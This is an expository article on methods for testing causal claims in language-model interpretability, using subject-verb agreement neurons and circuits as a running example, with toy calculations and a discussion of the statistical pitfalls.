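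faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the whole model's agreement margin, m(∅) is the margin when every MLP neuron has its average value, and m(C) is the margin when only the neurons in C keep their normal values. If these margins were 4, 0.5 and 3.8 in an invented case, faithfulness would be 3.3/3.5, or 94%. They also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact. The same fraction, calculated with the margin that remained, should then be close to 0.

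About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and circuits of about 200 did almost perfectly on both tests. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, although Arora and colleagues' circuit sizes count the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from the numbers in the MLPs' output, instead of the neurons' activity, had to be about 100 times as large.

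A group of a hundred neurons might still implement a collection of word-specific rules. If the templates use only a few dozen nouns, there would be two or three neurons for each noun. Held-out pairs from the same templates would not reveal this, because they use the same nouns.

The examples that activate these neurons most suggest a more general function. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs". Another, in layer 19, responds to plural subjects such as "they" and "The most common types". Such examples can mislead, as the BERT study showed, but a detector for one noun would be unlikely to respond to such varied words.

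In their other case studies, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every dataset and at many positions. Three of the four always-on neurons in the "an" experiment are among these 12, though the two teams identified them independently. Like the disturbing neuron in the invented sample, such neurons probably have high recall and low precision for almost any behaviour.

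### Word-specific rules or one number mechanism

Testing the model on new words is the best way to tell whether agreement depends on separate rules for each noun or on a shared representation of number. There are at least three possibilities, and each leads to different predictions. The model might have a separate rule for every noun. The vector for each token might already contain the noun's number, which a few shared neurons then detect. Or neurons that each detect only a few nouns might feed into shared number neurons.

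| Test | Separate rule for each noun | Shared neurons only | Noun detectors feeding shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the neurons on 250 nouns, ablate them, and test 250 other nouns | Little or no loss on the other nouns | Similar loss on both lists | Similar loss from ablating the shared neurons, little or none from ablating the detectors |
| Find the circuit for 10 nouns, then for 100 | About ten times as many neurons | About the same number | About ten times as many detectors, but no more shared neurons |
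| Give an invented noun and its plural in the prompt ("one dax, two daxen") and test "The daxen" | No reliable preference for "are" | "Are", with the usual neurons involved | "Are", with the usual shared neurons but not the usual detectors |

The invented plural should not end in "-s". A model with a separate rule for every familiar noun could still get "The wugs" right if it also had a rule for the ending, such as the nine-neuron group Shilov and colleagues found. With "daxen", the model has to get the number from the context. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a model with a shared number mechanism might still fail to identify "daxen" as plural from the prompt.

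Some of this evidence already exists for pythia-1b, where swapping the values of the 18-neuron circuit worked about as well on 13 new subjects as on the original ones. This is evidence against the model using a separate rule for each noun, but not against noun detectors in the first MLP layer, which the circuit leaves out. The 13 subjects were new to the search, but words like "lawyer" almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data, so an invented noun would be a stricter test.

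If a model does have shared number neurons, researchers can use them to test whether the "dog" neuron belongs to the agreement mechanism. They would ablate it on "The dog" twice, once normally and once with the shared neurons held at their usual values. If the loss disappears in the second run, the "dog" neuron affects the verb through the shared neurons, by signaling that the subject is singular, and so is part of the mechanism even with a recall of 2%. If the loss remains, the neuron promotes "is" by some other route, perhaps because "is" often follows "dog". The test works only if the researchers have found nearly all of the shared neurons, since an effect that passes through one they missed would look like a separate route.

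## Testing whether a component carries grammatical number

Holding "shared number neurons" at their usual values is a useful test only if those neurons carry number. No ablation can establish that, however general its effect. For example, a neuron might mark a noun as the subject but have the same value on "The key" and "The keys", so its value doesn't indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. Ablating it may still worsen agreement for every noun and in many structures, because later layers can no longer distinguish the subject from other nouns.

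Being able to read information from a component also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit equals i + j, another equals k, and a third equals i + j + k. A classifier could read i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit does not affect the output, which depends only on the third.

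*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must contain information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. An ablation shows at most that the model uses something in the component.

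### An algorithm with one variable

Causal abstraction tests both what a component represents and whether the network uses it. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small algorithm, then check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. In an example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, the algorithm adds the first two numbers, stores the result as S, and then adds the third. On (1, 2, 3) it returns 6. If S is replaced with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If part of a network stores S, copying that part's activity from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should also give 12.

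For agreement, the algorithm can be very short:

1. Set NUMBER to singular or plural, according to the subject.
2. Write "is" if NUMBER is singular and "are" if it is plural.

The researcher maps NUMBER to a component, then chooses a base prompt and a source prompt. The model runs on the base prompt, with the component's value taken from the source prompt. Under the algorithm, the verb should match the source in number. This is a paired swap, but the two prompts no longer have to be a minimal pair. The algorithm uses only the source's number, so "The keys" should work as well as "The dogs" as a source for "The dog".

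Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every question correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that correctly reports whether both of its inputs are true. The two inputs have four possible combinations, which make 16 ordered pairs. The proposed algorithm has two variables to swap for each pair, so there are 32 swaps. In six of them, the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

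### Four swaps with "dog" and "key"

In the toy model, the preference for "is" over "are" was 2N + 5D, where N is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and D is 1 only for "dog". The table shows the preference after swapping each neuron.

| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | After swapping N | After swapping D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs" | "The dog" | "is" | 2 ("is") | 3 ("is") |
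| "The keys" | "The dog" | "is" | 2 ("is") | 3 ("is") |
| "The dogs" | "The key" | "is" | 2 ("is") | −2 ("are") |
| "The key" | "The dogs" | "are" | −2 ("are") | 2 ("is") |

N has an IIA of 4/4 (100%), and D has an IIA of 2/4 (50%). Using different nouns is not enough to identify D as the detector, because D still passes the second test, where the nouns differ but the source happens to be "The dog". D fails when the number has to come from any other word.

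A larger test set separates the two neurons more clearly. Ten nouns, each in singular and plural, give 200 ordered pairs in which base and source differ in number. N succeeds on 190 of these (95%) and D on 10 (5%). On the two pairs made from "dog" and "dogs", each succeeds on one (50%).

All ten of N's failures are swaps into "The dog", where D still adds 5 and the preference becomes −2 + 5 = 3. N carries number on this prompt as well as on any other, but the algorithm is incomplete because it has no variable for the word "dog". An IIA below 100% therefore doesn't show whether the researcher chose the wrong component or left something out of the algorithm.

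The choice of pairs can also inflate the score. When base and source have the same number, the algorithm predicts no change, so even a neuron with no effect scores 100% on these pairs. Adding the 200 same-number pairs to the test would raise D from 5% to 52.5%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues counted only swaps that should change the output when they reported success rates. Results on same-number pairs are still worth reporting separately, because they reveal components that change the verb when it should stay the same.

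Their own experiment used a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They proposed a variable for the relation between the objects of the two sentences. In BERT, they found a set of 383 examples out of 1,000 within which every swap had the predicted effect. In an LSTM, the largest such set for any of their variables had 25 examples. Classifiers could identify the relation from nearly every place examined in BERT, but swaps often had the predicted effect at only a few of those places.

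### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses by resampling in ways that should preserve behaviour. Scrubbing measures whether the behaviour stays the same under every replacement that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, whereas IIA usually measures whether the output changes when it should.

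Suppose the hypothesis is that the verb depends only on N, and that N carries only number. Then replacing N's value with its value on any other prompt of the same number, and D's value with its value on any prompt at all, should be harmless. These replacements lower the toy model's average correct margin over the 20 prompts from 2.25 to 2.00, because D is now occasionally active on the wrong prompts. Under the rival hypothesis that the verb depends only on D, N's value comes from a random prompt and the average falls to 0.25.

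The first hypothesis is clearly better, but the average doesn't show that it fails on "The dog", where scrubbing lowers the expected margin from 7 to 2.25.

### Learning which direction to swap

In a real model, number may be spread over many neurons, so that swapping any one of them has little effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA for such directions. For a direction d of length 1, the swap is

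h_new = h_base + [d · (h_source − h_base)] d

where h_base and h_source are the vectors of activity on the two prompts. The vector takes on the source's value along d and keeps the base's values in every perpendicular direction. DAS starts from an arbitrary d, runs many swaps, and adjusts d by gradient descent so that the model more often gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs that the search hasn't used.

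Because DAS searches for whatever changes the verb, a high score may reflect how well the method can learn rather than what the model does. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks that include agreement, addressed this by adapting control tasks from earlier work on classifiers. In that work, researchers trained the same classifier on an arbitrary mapping and subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. If DAS can learn an arbitrary mapping almost as well as it learns agreement, its score on agreement is weak evidence about the model. DAS performed best in CausalGym, and for a while this was the main evidence in its favour on grammatical tasks.

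*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a later benchmark, has separate tracks for two questions that ablation studies often mix, which components a task needs and where a model stores a given variable. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the benchmark, the first track measures faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, and the second tests whether intervening on the variable changes the model's behaviour as expected. A circuit can do well on the first track even if no one knows what its components carry.

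DAS was the best method on the second track in the original benchmark. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

### One number signal for English and Spanish

It is also possible to find a direction without training it to change the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, ran paired swaps in Gemma 2B, in English and in Spanish. In both languages, an attention head labelled L13H7 had a large effect on the verb. (The head that carries number along a single direction in pythia-1b has the same label, but this is a coincidence.)

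They then applied principal component analysis to the head's output to find the directions in which it varied most. The first direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this signal. For the English and Spanish verbs tested, it promotes plural forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when its activation is negative.

To test whether the two languages share the signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from English prompts and added a multiple of it to the head's output on Spanish prompts. This changed the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction did the opposite. The most likely next words other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the intervention wasn't simply disrupting the prediction.

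However, this wasn't an interchange intervention, because they chose the size of the multiple on a validation set. The result shows that the English direction can control Spanish verbs at a suitable strength, but not that Spanish prompts normally produce a signal that strong. A stricter test would take the head's value along this direction on "The keys", insert it on "La llave" ("the key"), and count how often the plural verb then gets a higher probability than the singular. That rate would be an IIA across languages, because the test has no strength to adjust.

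The paired swaps within Spanish are separate evidence that the head matters there, so a shared number signal is still the most plausible explanation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who tested only Gemma models, also found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction weakened the Spanish preference but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

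A learned direction can pass every swap test even if the model doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens, and an example with three invented units reproduces it. Let the preference for "is" be 2b + c.

- Unit a is +1 on singular subjects and −1 on plural ones, but the output ignores it.
- Unit b is 0 on every prompt, but would change the output if it became active.
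- Unit c is +1 on singular subjects and −1 on plural ones, and the output uses it.

On "The key", the state (a, b, c) is (1, 0, 1) and the preference is 1. On "The keys", the state is (−1, 0, −1) and the preference is −1. Swapping c from "The keys" into "The key" gives (1, 0, −1) and changes the preference to −1, as expected.

Now swap along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines a and b but leaves out c. The difference between the states is (−2, 0, −2), and its value along d is −√2. The new state is therefore

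(1, 0, 1) − √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (0, −1, 1)

and the preference is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. This is exactly the preference on "The keys", although c still has its singular value. The swap used the difference in a, which Makelov and colleagues call the disconnected part, to activate b, the dormant part. It works in both directions and with every noun, so d has an IIA of 100%, the same as c.

Swapping all of a and b exposes the problem. The state becomes (−1, 0, 1), but the preference stays at 1 even though the swap transfers everything the two units contain.

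Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in the task with names. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent patterns of neuron activity leave its output unchanged. For the same task, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks on how the model uses it. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

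Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a faithful direction can also have a part that later layers ignore, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that changing the subject's number changes only the first of two units, while the output depends on their sum. The direction (1, 0) then carries number. But it equals half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and moving along (1, −1) doesn't change the sum. Having such a part therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion.

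This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that d carries number in the three-unit example. In the two-unit example, swapping the whole state changes the output, while swapping all of a and b doesn't. One could still say that a and b contain two genuine number signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it implausible that such pairs would exist in every MLP layer where the illusion can arise.

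### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole state into a general check. For small changes, the effect of a swap along d is approximately

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the source and base states, and w measures how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

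In the two-unit example, let Δ be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along the direction that carries number. But swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. A search that maximizes the effect will therefore return the halfway direction instead of the correct one.

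Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS's scores on CausalGym are a median of two to three times those from swapping the whole state. In their own experiments, they removed most of this excess by training DAS to match a target effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones. DAS's lead on CausalGym therefore came largely from its training objective, and doesn't show that it isolated the variables more cleanly. The excess may not show up in IIA, which measures only whether the verb changes, not the size of the effect.

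A study that reports a learned number direction should also report the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. This swap needs no training and shows how much of the effect the model's own states can produce there.

### Making gender control the verb

Comparing a direction with the whole state won't rule out every false one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used pythia-1b to test an algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, so that it predicts "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A model that has learned English should have no such mechanism.

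They trained swaps at the last token of the subject. With the rotations that ordinary DAS uses, the learned direction had some effect on the verb but didn't control it consistently. When the search could also stretch and skew just two dimensions, gender strongly controlled the verb's number on held-out prompts in many layers.

The explanation resembles the dormant pathway. One direction distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, another controls the verb, and the learned map connects them. The model may use both directions for other purposes, so neither has to be idle. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever two such directions separate the prompts and outputs clearly enough.

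To detect the problem, they looked at where ordinary prompts lie in the learned plane. They moved the model's state to many points in the plane and recorded how its preference between singular and plural verbs changed. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms. In the gender experiment, both groups of prompts lay in the singular region, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb.

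The gender task would also make a good control for studies of number. If the same search can make gender determine the verb form almost as well as number does, success with number is weak evidence about the model.

Parasite features can also arise when the hypothesis is plausible. The MIB benchmark includes a candidate variable for whether a two-digit sum requires carrying a one. Rotations failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible map found two dimensions that controlled it. Removing them lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model doesn't seem to need them. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated for the removal.

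### When any algorithm fits

If the map is unrestricted, the test is uninformative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The conditions are that each layer keeps every prompt distinguishable and can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's structure.

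The proof relies on the fact that if every prompt produces a different internal state, the state identifies the prompt. A flexible enough map can then compute what the algorithm would output after each swap and put the network in a state that produces that output. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with names, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but the researchers have no principled argument for them, and some networks store information nonlinearly.

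Geiger, Harding and Icard answer by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm, since the map gives real control over the output. But we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in new cases, and a map that fits only the cases used to construct it doesn't do that. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same method should work for arrows.

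The nonlinear maps do fail a test of this kind. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that IIA was low when the names in the test set differed from those in the training set. The equivalent test for agreement is to learn the direction on one list of nouns and measure IIA on another. The gender experiment shows that success on held-out prompts isn't always enough, so the control task and the comparison with ordinary prompts are still necessary.

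The same controls are needed to interpret the 2025 shared task, where methods with nonlinear components improved substantially at locating variables. Some of these methods may have found variables that linear methods miss, but greater flexibility can raise the score by itself.

The objection is much weaker for swaps of a neuron or head that the researcher chose in advance, because there is no map to fit. Choosing the best of 131,000 neurons can still pick one that scores well by chance, which is a reason to measure IIA on new prompts. Such chance results are far less likely than with a trained map.

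The third condition for representation, that a component can be wrong, suggests a test that no search has been trained to pass. Suppose a model sometimes prefers "are" after prompts like "The key to the cabinets". If a neuron carries the subject's number to the verb, its value should be closer to its usual plural value when the model makes this mistake, and resetting it to its usual singular value should often correct the verb. If the neuron already has its usual singular value on those prompts, the error must arise elsewhere, and researchers would have to look for what overrides the neuron.

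## Which evidence supports which claim

The number of these tests a neuron must pass depends on what a researcher wants to claim about it. One ablation is nearly enough to claim that a neuron supports "is" after "The dog", but calling it part of the agreement mechanism requires much more evidence.

### Sparsity, generality, selectivity and faithfulness

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues argue that a good causal explanation covers the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. This gives four criteria. An explanation should use as little of the model as possible (sparsity), hold for the widest range of inputs (generality), explain the behaviour under study and little else (selectivity), and match what the whole model does (faithfulness).

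Each criterion is easy to meet if one ignores the others. The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself on every input, but it isn't sparse, and it also produces every other behaviour. A single neuron is very sparse but rarely accounts for much of the agreement margin. Adding any neurons that take over after "often" would make the pythia-1b circuit more general but less sparse. Mueller and colleagues therefore aim for a Pareto optimum, a set of components that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Several sets can qualify. Twenty neurons that reproduce 80% of a margin and 200 that reproduce 98% might both qualify, and the choice between them would then depend on the purpose of the study.

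Mueller and colleagues report that, of the four criteria, researchers commonly measure faithfulness and increasingly measure sparsity. Fewer studies measure generality, because this requires examples unlike those used to find the circuit, and these may need careful construction. Few studies measure or even discuss selectivity, because researchers assume that a small, faithful circuit will also be selective. The survey calls for more work to check this assumption. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a reason to doubt it, since its circuits of heads and MLP layers were barely specific to their tasks.

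The "dog" neuron, or a neuron that disturbs many predictions, could therefore go undetected in an agreement circuit if a study reports only faithfulness and sparsity.

### Five claims about a component

The table lists claims roughly in order of how hard they are to establish.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the verb on these prompts | Ablating it lowers the agreement margin by more than ablating matched controls | No loss, or no more than from matched controls |
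| It contributes to agreement in general | The loss recurs with nouns, verbs and sentence structures that played no part in the search | The loss occurs only with a few words or one structure |
| It is selective for agreement | Closely related behaviours, such as preferring "is" to "was", lose a much smaller share of their margin | They lose a similar share |
| It carries grammatical number | Its value from a prompt with a different noun makes the verb match that noun's number | Swaps work for a few nouns only, or its value is the same for singular and plural |
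| It is the complete mechanism | It reproduces the model's choices prompt by prompt with the rest ablated, no preference survives without it, and no rival explanation fits equally well | The rest of the model still distinguishes singular from plural, or a different set of components does equally well |

A component can fail one test and still pass a later one. For example, a neuron that carries grammatical number for both verbs and reflexive pronouns fails the third test but can pass the fourth.

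Ablating D, the "dog" neuron from the toy model, lowers the margin on "The dog" by 5. Few matched neurons would lower it by as much, so the first claim is true. Ablating D has no effect on held-out nouns, so the claim in the second row is false.

Skipping that row would be a serious mistake. Suppose D affects the choice between "is" and "are" after "The dog" but not the choice between "is" and "was". A researcher who went straight from the first test to the third, using only sentences about dogs, would wrongly report a selective agreement neuron. The fourth test would reveal the error, because swaps of D succeed only when the number comes from "The dog".

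The result in the second row applies only to D. A group of noun detectors that includes a "dog" neuron might still pass the second test, but the claim would then be about the group.

The pythia-1b circuit gets further than D but doesn't reach the last row, since part of the agreement margin survives without it.

### Resampling nouns instead of prompts

A fixed model gives the same output for the same prompt, so an ablation effect on one prompt has no random error. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, because other nouns and sentences might have given a different average. Adding ten more sentences about dogs does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they don't test other nouns.

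Suppose a researcher puts ten singular nouns, including "dog", into 100 sentences each. Ablating neuron D lowers the model's score by 5 on each of the 100 "dog" prompts and has no effect on the other 900, so the average drop is 0.5. If the researcher treats all 1,000 prompts as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.59, and D looks like an agreement neuron with a small but very reliable effect.

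A cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty more accurately. The researcher draws ten nouns at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps all 100 prompts for each noun drawn, and calculates the average loss. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages range from 0 to 1.5. "Dog" is missing from about 35% of the draws, and in those the average loss is exactly 0.

Sentence templates should also be resampled, since 1,000 sentences built from one template test only one sentence structure. With only four or five templates, however, resampling can't reliably estimate how much the effect varies across English sentences, so it is better to report the result for each template separately.

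A study can also miss a neuron like D by chance. If 2% of the prompts in the pool contain "dog", a random sample of 50 will include none of them 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and the neuron will appear to do nothing. In a larger sample, averaging will make its effect look small unless the study also reports the loss for each noun, or at least the largest losses.

### Testing 86,016 neurons at once

The six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that contain the neurons for the word after "an" have 86,016 MLP neurons. If none of them affected agreement and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 4,300 would pass by chance.

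In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT model and 300 film-review sentences. Several patterns in the untrained model's activity correlated significantly, at the 5% level, with whether a review was positive.

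The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 86,016 neurons, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000006. A comparison with random controls would need about 1.7 million control sets per neuron to reach that level. It takes less computation to select 20 candidate neurons on one list of nouns and test only those on another. The threshold is then 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which requires 399 control sets per neuron.

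A statistically significant effect can still be unimportant, because with enough prompts a researcher can reliably distinguish almost any neuron's average effect from zero, however small. The correction also doesn't remove the "dog" neuron, because its effect on "The dog" is real and large.

### Putting published circuits to the test

Researchers have applied stricter tests to whole circuits than to single neurons. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals:

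- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the original model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

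Two of the circuits come from small transformers compiled from written rules, so their mechanisms are known. The other four come from trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | passed | passed | passed |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | failed | passed | passed |
| Completing Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
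| Choosing the right name | failed | failed | failed |
| Choosing a later year | failed | failed | failed |

The last two circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and about half of those from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The two circuits clearly contain important parts of the mechanism, but they don't meet the standard in the last row of the table of claims.

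Passing Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes when the test detects no departure from the ideal, which can happen because there are too few prompts to reveal one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. The names circuit originally scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured it with other reasonable methods. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. When they ablated connections only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did. Ablating connections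 at every position gave a lower score.

A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average the margins before computing a percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose that the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The circuit's average margin is 85% of the model's, but the percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the names circuit, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

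Some of the sensitivity arises because different ablations define different tasks. If zero ablation removes everything outside an agreement circuit, the circuit has to establish that a verb comes next and choose its form. If the components outside the circuit instead take their values from the plural version of the prompt, they still indicate that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a faithfulness score also includes the interaction effects among all the components outside the circuit.

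### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can perfectly reproduce a network's answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations in terms of logical operations.

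They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where swaps had exactly the effects each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect fits in total. Two incompatible explanations can therefore both get a perfect score on an interchange test. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't solve this problem.

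These networks are tiny, and a function with two binary inputs gives few chances to tell explanations apart. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has to do far more than that with the same components, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models. Some rival circuits may also be more similar than they look, like the circuits for rare and common words.

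An exhaustive search is impossible in language models, but researchers can at least check whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in three models for the names task, the later-year task and subject-verb agreement. They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. The average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections with that overlap would share about 14.

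Much of the variation comes from differences between individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. When the effect was estimated with a fast approximation that many circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Small changes in the sample of prompts can then move a connection above or below the cut-off.

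A search can repeatedly find similar circuits that explain the model poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for agreement were relatively stable across seven search settings. Each had an overlap of at least 0.53 with the most typical one, while the lowest overlaps were 0.09 for the later-year task and 0.07 for the names task. But the agreement circuits gave a different answer from the whole model on 73% to 76% of prompts.

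Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. For agreement, it would make sense to resample whole nouns too, since a circuit that changes whenever "dog" is missing from the sample probably contains connections specific to that word.

### Matching the wording to the intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many disputed findings come from a mismatch between the quantity a study measured and the one its wording implies. They use three levels of causal question from Pearl's work. Applied to a number neuron, the levels are:

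1. **Association:** does the neuron's activity differ between singular and plural subjects?
2. **Intervention:** does changing its activity change the verb, on average, over these prompts?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, would the verb have been different if the neuron's activity had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Even at the right level, the evidence may fit several explanations, so finding one circuit that works doesn't justify calling it "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If swapping a set of components changes the verb, changing them is enough to alter the behaviour, but the model might still be able to produce that behaviour without them. They therefore recommend running the swap in both directions.

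A pilot study used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, to compare wording and evidence in 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could imply more than the method showed. The 95% interval, 44% to 63%, comes from resampling whole papers, for the same reason that agreement studies should resample whole nouns. The percentage depends on how one reads common terms such as "encodes" and "the circuit", which the study treats as third-level claims though many authors use them loosely. Without the cases that rest only on such conventions, it falls to 47.0%. The percentage measures how readers might misunderstand a claim, and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

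Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for simple questions about a network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a neuron and compare the verbs the model produces. Méloux and colleagues note in their study of variance that one can calculate a component's effect exactly for a given prompt and replacement value. This calculation doesn't show whether backup components should be free to respond, or whether "grammatical number" correctly describes what the neuron carries.

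Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness without separating it from the assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. They propose that researchers name their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For example, a study of grammatical agreement might state the assumption that mean ablation removes only information about grammatical number, then test it with a paired swap.

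### When a useful component is enough

Some researchers would judge a finding by how useful it is in practice. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to measure progress by success on well-chosen practical tasks instead of internal scores. In their paper on rival circuits, Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones let people predict or control the model.

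This argument works well when the goal is editing. An engineer who wants to stop a model from writing "The dog are" can adjust the "dog" neuron without showing that it carries grammatical number or belongs to a general mechanism. The edit has to work in the sentences where the error occurs and leave other behaviour unchanged. For this purpose, Mueller and colleagues put performance on the practical task first. They cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the places where causal tests locate a mechanism aren't always the best ones to edit.

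Prediction requires even less causal evidence. A monitor that warns of likely agreement errors can use a neuron that has no effect on the verb, as long as the neuron's activity predicts the errors.

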